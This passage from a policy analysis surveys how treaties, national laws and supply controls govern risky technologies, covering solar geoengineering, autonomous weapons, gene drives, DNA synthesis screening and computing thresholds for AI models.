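People who could have acted but chose not to are even harder to count. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their restraint, but a biologist who quietly drops a dangerous experiment leaves no public record. Because nobody knows how many people had the chance, these cases can't show how often a capable actor goes ahead. They do show that some do, including people who had heard the objections and people who had been refused permission.

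## What treaties require of states, and where they stop

No treaty in force forbids a country to cool the planet on its own. Lawyers for an injured neighbour would cite several that come close, but a determined government could get around each of them. Some gaps exist because diplomats never agreed to discuss a subject. Others exist because of how a treaty defines the banned activity, because few states accepted it, or because a party can leave.

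### Getting onto the agenda

Switzerland has tried twice to start talks on solar geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly, a meeting of all UN members that normally decides by consensus. In March 2019, Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the assembly to commission a report on geoengineering technologies and how governments might control them. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, preferring to leave the subject to the UN's panel of climate scientists. Delegates also disagreed about whether the text should mention precaution, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

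In February 2024 Switzerland returned with a request for a group of experts on solar geoengineering alone. This time the main objection came from African governments, supported by countries including Colombia, Mexico and Vanuatu. They feared that an expert group would make the technology respectable, and they wanted the assembly to oppose its use. Other delegations would not accept that, and Switzerland again withdrew its request.

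Neither proposal would have restricted anyone, but governments still could not agree to commission a study. The opponents in 2024 included some of the countries with the most to fear from someone deploying the technology alone.

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, offers an explanation for such failures. When a technology is new, nobody knows how its benefits and harms will turn out, and only a few countries have the means to use it. Those countries expect most of the benefits while the rest expect most of the risks, so few deals would leave both sides better off. The uncertainty and the gap between countries both shrink as the technology matures, but by then governments tend to turn the existing soft rules into law with little change in substance. The theory adds to the Collingridge dilemma because it implies that a weak early declaration can do lasting damage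 by setting the pattern for the treaty that follows.

### Negotiating by consensus

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs, called a meeting of experts on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in each of the next three years, and then a more formal group took over. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) reports that by December 2021 governments could barely agree on ten more days of talks for the following year.

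Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Such a rule tends to stop good proposals as well as bad ones, though diplomats can at least trade concessions.

In 2026 a treaty on AI weapons briefly looked possible. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript. In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, released a draft proposing that governments negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*.

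The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Løvold, who works for a group campaigning for a treaty, describes the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning the majority had given up on a guaranteed treaty and was offering only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the prohibitions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

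The expert group on autonomous weapons will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. His assessment is reasonable, because governments in these talks had never before set out to draft an international instrument. However, either Russia or the United States can still veto whatever the group produces.

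Countries that want stricter rules also use their power to block decisions. At the UN climate conference that closed in Antalya on 22 November, the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a main decision that did not mention fossil fuels, and the conference ended without a main decision.

Governments can avoid the veto by negotiating in another forum. In the 1990s the conventional weapons talks failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, so Canada and like-minded states wrote a separate treaty in 1997 that banned them completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A solar geoengineering treaty that the United States and China did not join would not bind the two states that Horton and colleagues think could sustain a planet-wide programme against opposition.

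### Defining what the treaty covers

The Environmental Modification Convention grew out of the Vietnam War, when American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1975, and the convention entered into force in October 1978.

The Environmental Modification Convention's definition of environmental modification includes any deliberate manipulation of natural processes that changes the composition or dynamics of the atmosphere. Spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere clearly qualifies. The effects must also be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a few months or about a season, so even a modest aerosol programme would pass both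 tests.

But the convention bans only "military or any other hostile use" and expressly exempts peaceful use. A government that injected aerosols to protect its people from lethal heat would have no hostile purpose, even if the rains then failed in another country. The ban also protects only the convention's 78 parties, so more than a hundred UN members could not invoke it even against an openly hostile programme.

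A harder case would be a government that pursued geoengineering for strategic advantage, as Lazard suspects some may. If it threatened to shift a rival's rainfall, the convention would probably apply. If it merely kept cooling the planet after a neighbour complained of drought, the neighbour would have to show that the harm was the aim and not a side effect. The neighbour's remedy would be to complain to the UN Security Council, where all five states with a veto are among the ten that might build the fleet.

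Agreement probably required the narrow definition. Both superpowers wanted to keep their civilian weather programmes, and neither expected to lose much by giving up weather as a weapon.

### Waiting for enough acceptances

The London Protocol is a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea. In October 2013, fifteen months after Russ George's boat began releasing iron off Haida Gwaii, its parties adopted an amendment against such releases. The amendment would turn their 2008 resolution on ocean fertilisation into binding law.

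The amendment bars governments from letting anyone place matter in the sea for the kinds of marine geoengineering it lists, unless the list says they may permit it. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and governments may permit it only for research. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the parties had already agreed, in a 2008 resolution, that deployment counted as dumping and "should not be allowed". The amendment keeps the substance of that resolution and makes it more binding, much as Rabitz's theory predicts.

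The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it first, and even then it will bind only those that have accepted it, according to the University of Oregon's treaty database. The Protocol has more than 50 parties, so about 36 must accept. The United Kingdom was the first to do so, according to *WhatsNew 627*, a bulletin from the International Maritime Organization. By 2024, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany had also accepted, bringing the total to six. At that rate, the other thirty acceptances would take more than fifty years. Canada, where George's boat was based, was not among the six.

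At their 2025 meeting, the parties drew up a work plan to increase ratifications, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. They also noted that private companies were carrying out marine geoengineering and that it could do harm.

People now want to use techniques that are not on the list, such as making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, sinking plant matter into the deep ocean, and making the sea surface more reflective. The parties are still working out how to define and assess these techniques. They are also trying to agree on what it means for an experiment to bring no direct financial gain, which is one of the amendment's tests for real research. The definition matters to any company that plans to pay for its trials by selling carbon credits, as Planktos did.

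Even if it received every acceptance, the amendment would cover only matter placed in the sea. It would not cover a fleet releasing sulphur at an altitude of 20 kilometres.

### States that stay outside

The Convention on Biological Diversity, by contrast, covers living things everywhere and has 196 parties, including nearly every government in the world. In 2010 its conference of the parties adopted what campaigners call a moratorium on geoengineering. Under this decision, no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks. Small scientific studies in a controlled setting are exempt.

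The decision "invites" governments to "consider" this guidance according to their national circumstances, which is much softer wording than "moratorium" suggests. The convention also gives its conference no general power to bind the parties, so most lawyers regard the decision as advisory, as Parson did in the dispute over Haida Gwaii.

In 2016 more than 160 campaign groups asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on releasing gene drives, and the parties declined. In 2018 the parties adopted a compromise that calls on governments to take a precautionary approach. It says governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound assessment of the particular case. Where appropriate, they should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Supporters and opponents of gene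 drives both claimed the compromise as a success, which suggests that it left a lot open to interpretation.

The Cartagena Protocol, a separate agreement under the convention, contains binding rules on modified organisms. An exporter must notify the importing country and get its consent before the first shipment of organisms for release there. But if organisms released in one country are likely to spread into another on their own, the first country only has to notify and consult its neighbour, which cannot veto the release. This is the most important case for a gene drive in mosquitoes.

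None of these rules bind the United States, which never ratified the convention and cannot join the Protocol without doing so. The treaty with the broadest decisions on both technologies therefore doesn't cover a country that has one of the largest biotechnology industries and could build an aerosol fleet. Make Sunsets moved its balloons from Mexico, which is a party to the convention, to the United States because Mexico announced a ban. A company that wanted to avoid the convention could make the same move.

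### Checking that parties comply

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons and has 189 parties, but it has no inspectors. Governments are supposed to exchange annual reports about their laboratories through a small office in Geneva, though many do not send them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague with several hundred staff who inspect factories and investigate alleged attacks. Trager attributes the difference to governments' belief that chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield, which made them care more about ensuring that their rivals had none.

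Biology is also harder to inspect. The convention prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's plans. Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

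Accusations go unresolved because there is no trusted body to investigate them. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia has accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council in 2022, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. A permanent member could veto an investigation into its own conduct even if the complaint were well founded. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from scientists who defected.

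Verification would matter less for a large aerosol programme, since thousands of flights a year would be hard to miss. A government worried about a neighbour's gene drive would face much the same problem as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system for verifying compliance.

### Leaving

A treaty party that wants to act alone may be able to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

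North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Many states do not accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, having used its years of membership to build up the reactor and skills it needed.

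Exit terms differ a good deal between treaties:

| Treaty | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months, citing extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months, but no exit during a war | Five European states, 2025–26 |
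| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, but no exit during a war | Nobody |

The European states left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Governments tend to leave a treaty when they start to see a use for what it bans. ThePrint, an Indian news site, described the European departures as part of the tense background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

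The Environmental Modification Convention has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a party may therefore leave only if the other parties consent, the negotiators meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that wants to leave but has no legal way to do so might just ignore the treaty.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how exit terms affect the value of a limit, using a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Each party gives up some progress in return for confidence that its rivals are doing the same, and the exit clause determines how far ahead each party can be confident of that.

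Finke recommends that parties give four months' notice of withdrawal. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such facility so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond as the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had shorter notice periods.

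A short notice period for withdrawal protects parties against outsiders but weakens their protection against each other. A party that had quietly prepared could give notice and be training above the cap four months later, leaving its rivals only that long to react. Finke accepts this risk because a government that sees no lawful way out is less likely to join and more likely to cheat. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

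An expiry date causes a different problem, because AI companies confident that a cap would lapse after five years could spend those years preparing to expand rapidly on the day it ended. The cap would then have delayed the danger and perhaps made it arrive more suddenly. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which its limits would end because they had achieved their purpose. Finke proposes a new organisation that would spend the five years working out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. The parties would have to agree to those conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume training could therefore refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end.

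The same reasoning applies to other technologies, with different time spans. If a treaty banned aerosol flights but did not cover preparation, a party could spend fifteen years lawfully building aircraft and airfields, then withdraw with three months' notice. To be worth much, the ban would have to cover preparation too. For a gene drive, even twelve months' notice would only postpone an irreversible release, though it would give neighbours a year to change the government's mind.

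A framework can quickly lose its most powerful member. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave both the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate on global warming, and the UN's panel of climate scientists. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) collected reactions from people who study solar geoengineering. Jesse Reynolds, a scholar of geoengineering law, thought the move could weaken cooperation and leave a gap for China to fill. Nils Gilman suggested that smaller coalitions might now set standards. Michael Thompson saw unilateral action as one symptom of a wider decline in respect for shared rules. If he is right, a better-drafted treaty would help only a little.

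### Whether the law already restricts solar geoengineering

Customary law has fewer of these gaps and no withdrawal clause. In November 2026, a group of legal, social and natural scientists argued that customary law already requires governments not to develop solar geoengineering. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) explains the reasoning in their article in the journal *Earth System Governance*.

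The group's argument begins with the duty of due diligence, which recent advisory opinions of international courts have confirmed includes precaution. Precaution ordinarily means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. The group argues that nobody could obtain that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only a full-scale programme would reveal the effects on the climate, and such a programme would impose those risks. It concludes that governments should allow no deployment, outdoor experiments or development of the technology, while ordinary climate research continues freely.

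The group also answers the claim that the world may need solar geoengineering to stay below 1.5°C of warming, the Paris Agreement's main temperature goal. It reads the goal as referring to pathways that exceed 1.5°C briefly or not at all. A world that went far beyond 1.5°C and masked the excess warming with particles would have missed the goal and added a second large intervention in the climate.

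Supporters of research read precaution differently. The UN climate convention says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against climate change where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Supporters take this to mean that governments should study anything that might limit the damage. A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but called further research under global oversight prudent. The Amsterdam group regards that as a misreading of precaution because it thinks many of the problems are not gaps in knowledge that research could fill.

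The group's case is strongest against surprise deployment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border, and other rulings require states to notify and consult those at risk. A government that launched a planet-wide programme without doing either would almost certainly break the law, whatever its motives. The group has a weaker case for opposing every outdoor experiment. Releasing a few kilograms of particles cannot show what a full programme would do to the monsoon, but it can show whether the particles clump together, and it poses almost no risk to anyone. Even the 2010 biodiversity decision, which is stricter than most rules on the subject, allows some small studies.

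A little international law also applies to marine geoengineering. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that marine geoengineering would violate the law of the sea if it turned one type of pollution into another. The tribunal did not decide whether any particular technique does this.

An injured state would still need a court, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides have accepted its authority. Of the ten states that might build an aerosol fleet, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Canada and India have done so in advance, with exceptions, while the United States, China, Russia, France and Brazil have not. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without the deployer's consent, as it did on climate change in 2023 at Vanuatu's urging. That opinion took more than two years and was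 not binding, but one obtained before any deployment would make it harder for a government to claim that the law was unclear.

### What incomplete treaties still achieve

Treaties with gaps can still be useful. Trager argues that the weapons conventions matter even though states have violated them. By 2022, Syria was the only country that had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and no scientist could openly admit to working on them. A government that wants such weapons has to build them in secret, without published research or foreign colleagues, which makes the work slower and probably worse. Trager accepts that nobody can know how many countries would have built biological weapons without the convention.

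The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later nine do, and only one of them, North Korea, got them by leaving the treaty. Along with the treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme held the number down.

Weak agreements can also grow into stronger ones, so Rabitz's warning that early rules lock in their own weaknesses evidently has exceptions. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by a Canadian peace organisation, looked at six weapons treaties and found that less restrictive agreements had preceded all of them. The ban on landmines followed a 1980 protocol that only regulated their use and that many people considered a failure. Consensus can also succeed, and in 1995 it produced a rare example of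 governments acting in time. The parties to the conventional weapons convention, which is now stuck on autonomous weapons, banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in war.

These successes may be a poor guide to how states would treat a technology that powerful states badly want. Trager notes that chemical and biological weapons were an easier case because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons, and that arms control generally does not happen "when it limits the power of the powerful". States also gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Few governments want solar geoengineering now, which makes this a comparatively good time to agree on limits, but a country that had lost thousands of people to a heatwave might value it far more than any army valued blinding lasers.

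A treaty can also hinder a deployer that never joins. Some of the states that could build an aerosol fleet would need foreign airfields, engines, spare parts or insurance. Host countries can refuse to help without a treaty, as the Canary Islands did when they turned away Planktos's ship before the main treaty decisions on ocean fertilisation. But a treaty that barred host countries and suppliers from helping a lone aerosol programme would give them a legal reason to refuse, and less need to worry that a neighbour would take the business.

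## Reaching companies and individuals through national law and suppliers

A treaty on gene drives would bind the governments that accepted it, but the person who released the animals would probably work for a university or a company. A treaty reaches that person through five steps: governments accept an international duty, each passes a national law, an agency issues licences under that law, inspectors check the licence holders, and a court or regulator penalises anyone who breaks the rules. If one step is missing, the later ones achieve little.

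### From a treaty to a laboratory

The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. The United States ratified it in 1975 but did not pass a criminal law to carry out that duty until 1990. Offenders can go to prison for life. Laboratories that keep any of several dozen listed germs and toxins must register with the government, and staff who handle them need security clearance from the FBI. The government inspects these laboratories and can revoke the registration of any that break the rules.

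In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from one of the listed bacteria. The university should have reported the infection immediately but did so only in April 2007, after a campaign group called the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's work on the listed germs, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million. Because of registration, the authorities had an obvious breach to punish, but for over a year inspectors had relied on the university to report itself.

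US federal law does not require a license for solar geoengineering, and the maximum fine for failing to report a launch is $10,000. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida followed in 2025 with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Some support for these bans came from people who believe the false "chemtrails" theory that ordinary aircraft trails are secret spraying. The company Make Sunsets can comply with both state laws by launching from Nevada.

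### Three international duties

International law has several ways of making governments answer for private people. These three differ in how much they demand and how many activities they cover:

| | Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Security Council Resolution 1540 | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States bound** | More than 115 parties | All UN members | All states |
| **Activities covered** | Everything private actors do in space | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Anything likely to cause serious harm abroad |
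| **What a state must do** | Authorise and supervise | Ban acquisition and control materials | Take reasonable steps |
| **Who checks** | Nobody routinely | A Security Council committee | A court, if both sides accept one |

During negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies. Article VI, the compromise, allows companies to operate there only with the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, which is as responsible for their actions as for its own. A government therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

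A related convention of 1972 makes states pay for any damage on the ground from objects they launch, even if nobody was at fault. A state is also liable if someone else uses its territory or facilities for the launch. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. This liability gives governments a financial reason to take licensing seriously, and many require satellite operators to buy insurance.

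Article VI still fails when a licensing agency lacks information or another country does not check the agency's decisions. Swarm's satellites reached orbit on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused the company a licence. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon with thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. An American foundation had added them to its part of the cargo, and its founder later admitted that he had not told the Israeli team. The animals probably did no harm, but regulators could hardly have reviewed cargo that the lander's own operators did not know about.

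Penalties can also be too small to matter. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission imposed a $150,000 fine on Dish, a broadcaster with annual revenue of more than $16 billion, for leaving an old satellite well short of the disposal orbit the company had promised.

Article VI would cover a company that put mirrors in orbit to shade the Earth, but not one that released aerosols at an altitude of 20 kilometres, which is far below where space begins under any usual definition.

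### Resolution 1540

In October 2003 investigators stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. A company in Malaysia had made them for the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to several governments. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law, and its police cleared the company.

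The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, partly in response to the Khan network. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track and protect related materials, police their borders and control exports. The Council used its power to bind every UN member, so no government could avoid the duty by declining to sign. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were writing law for all other states.

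A committee with a small staff of experts reviews what governments report, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. The resolution asks for "appropriate effective" laws without defining that phrase, and national laws vary enormously. Controls on biological materials are particularly weak, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to help governments control them. Malaysia did not pass a full export control law until 2010, six years after the resolution.

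Resolution 1540 is aimed at actors like Aum Shinrikyo. It does not cover a start-up that wants to cool the planet, a biologist who releases a gene drive to fight malaria, or a developer that publishes an AI model, because none of them is trying to obtain a weapon. Governments also found it easy to agree on because they were restricting terrorists and smugglers more than themselves. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a similar resolution on solar geoengineering, and each might want to keep the option of deploying the technology.

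### Due diligence and the no-harm rule

Due diligence is the standard courts use to judge whether a state has obeyed the no-harm rule, which forbids a state to let people use its territory to cause significant harm abroad. How much a government must do depends on the size of the risk and what the government knew about it. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described the standard for protecting the climate as stringent, so a token law would not satisfy it.

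The duty applies to every technology in this field, including those not yet invented, but it depends on what the government knew or should have known. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. The court did not determine who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them. A government that overlooked a balloon launch from a car park, or a few cages of insects in a private laboratory, could more plausibly claim that it did not know.

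Victims may also wait a long time for compensation. The court awarded it to Britain in 1949, but Albania did not agree to settle until 1992. In a 2015 case between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, the court found that Costa Rica should have studied the environmental effects of a road along their border before building it. Nicaragua received no money because it could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. A country that blamed a drought on someone else's aerosols could fail to win compensation for the same reason.

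Make Sunsets' balloons are far too small to harm anyone abroad, so the United States probably doesn't breach any duty by allowing them. Open-weight models are a harder case because the harm comes from people who use them later, and no international court has decided whether a government must stop a company from publishing one.

### Moving to a laxer country

Companies larger than Make Sunsets can also move to escape a rule. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the deep seabed, spent years preparing to apply to the international authority that governs mining there, with Nauru and Tonga as its sponsors. In April 2025, before the authority had finished its rules, the company applied instead to the United States, which never joined the treaty that created the authority.

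In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that poor countries sponsoring mining companies must meet the same general standards as rich ones. Otherwise, it warned, companies would register in sponsoring states "of convenience", as shipowners register vessels wherever the rules suit them. Common standards help only if every country that might attract companies adopts them.

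A government can also make its law apply to its citizens abroad. The American biological weapons law covers offences committed by or against Americans anywhere in the world. A law with the same reach would have covered an American who flew balloons from Mexico, but investigators would still need help from the country where the offence took place. A country that wants the investment may be reluctant to help.

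### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A supply control is a rule on the sellers of something a deployer needs. It can be easier to enforce than a rule on users because there are usually fewer sellers than users. It also takes effect before anything has been released. The Future of Humanity Institute worried in 2014 that new technologies would have no bottleneck comparable to uranium. Synthetic DNA and advanced chips are partial exceptions.

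Biologists order DNA online by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some laboratories make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

Suppliers that screen orders run two checks. In customer screening, they find out who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. In sequence screening, software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such material, so a match does not imply wrongdoing. A specialist reviews the matched order, may ask the customer to explain it, and then fills or refuses it.

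The two checks work best together because malicious orders are rare. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would then see about 10,000 false alarms for each malicious order. They can clear most of these quickly if they know which orders came from established customers, such as a vaccine laboratory.

The United States moved from voluntary towards compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software verified by the National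 Institute of Standards and Technology, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The institute will now test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the previous American framework. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

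These rules still don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would do more, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Until Congress passes such a law, a future president can rewrite the policy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad political support from both parties and the industry, but warns of deadlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over their regulators.

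The European Commission proposed binding rules on synthetic DNA in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the EU's national governments must both approve the text before it can apply. British guidance published in 2024 asks suppliers to screen but does not compel them. Screening in Europe is therefore mostly voluntary in 2026.

China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of listed equipment and biological materials to register their purchases so that the authorities can trace them. It forbids private individuals to buy or own the listed items, which is stricter than the American policy. China does not appear to have a specific national law that makes every DNA supplier screen every order, but some of its largest suppliers follow an international industry code that commits them to doing so.

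### Why the laxest supplier matters most

A buyer can get a dangerous order filled even if nineteen of twenty suppliers would refuse it, because only one has to accept. This has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, since the most permissive supplier decides for everyone. If each of the twenty had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the order, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20).

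*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those did it correctly, 28 per cent of all suppliers would still miss a dangerous order.

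The targets make more sense alongside another of their aims, that a malicious buyer should be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. Such a buyer would have a 72 per cent chance of getting caught on the first attempt. But a refusal that nobody reports only delays the buyer by a few days, whereas a report to the police can end the whole plan. The new American requirement to report flagged orders may therefore do more good than the requirement to refuse them. Monrad and colleagues are working on better ways to pass such warnings to the police.

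Competition discourages screening, because screening costs money and a supplier that skips it can charge less. According to NTI, the new policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the entire US market. Their request fits the public interest, even if they also want to burden smaller rivals.

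American rules can influence suppliers abroad without a treaty. A foreign company that wants orders from federally funded laboratories will have to meet the standard. Hopkins suggests that access to the US market could spread screening more effectively than diplomacy. The rules have the least influence on suppliers with no American customers, which may include those that most need to change.

Screening is also limited because it looks for dangerous pathogens and toxins, so it would do little to stop a well-intentioned team from building a gene drive out of harmless-looking parts. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. *Deterrence by Resilience*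 (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats screening as one part of prevention, alongside detection, tracing the source of an attack, and response. Monrad and colleagues admit that advances in biology and AI could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then move their effort elsewhere.

### Computing thresholds

For AI, regulators have looked for something they can measure before a model exists. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more operations have generally produced more capable models. A computing threshold applies extra rules to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working for three months at a typical rate, would perform 10^26 operations.

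The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect the model from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Large developers of models above that threshold must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

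A threshold of this kind is a filter, since the number of operations does not measure what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend thresholds even though they want a far stricter regime than any now in force, one that could halt large training runs worldwide. They argue that a count of operations is objective and that regulators can apply it before training begins, while tests of a finished model may miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

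The main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined 38 sets of tests into a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes trained in the same way gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, or about six.

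At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train takes 10^26 / 6², or about 3 × 10^24, two years later. That is below both the Californian and the European thresholds, and close to what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

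The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k rests on three families of Llama models, made by Meta. Across those families, the yearly gain ranged from none to fiftyfold:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Never |
| 6 times | 3 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

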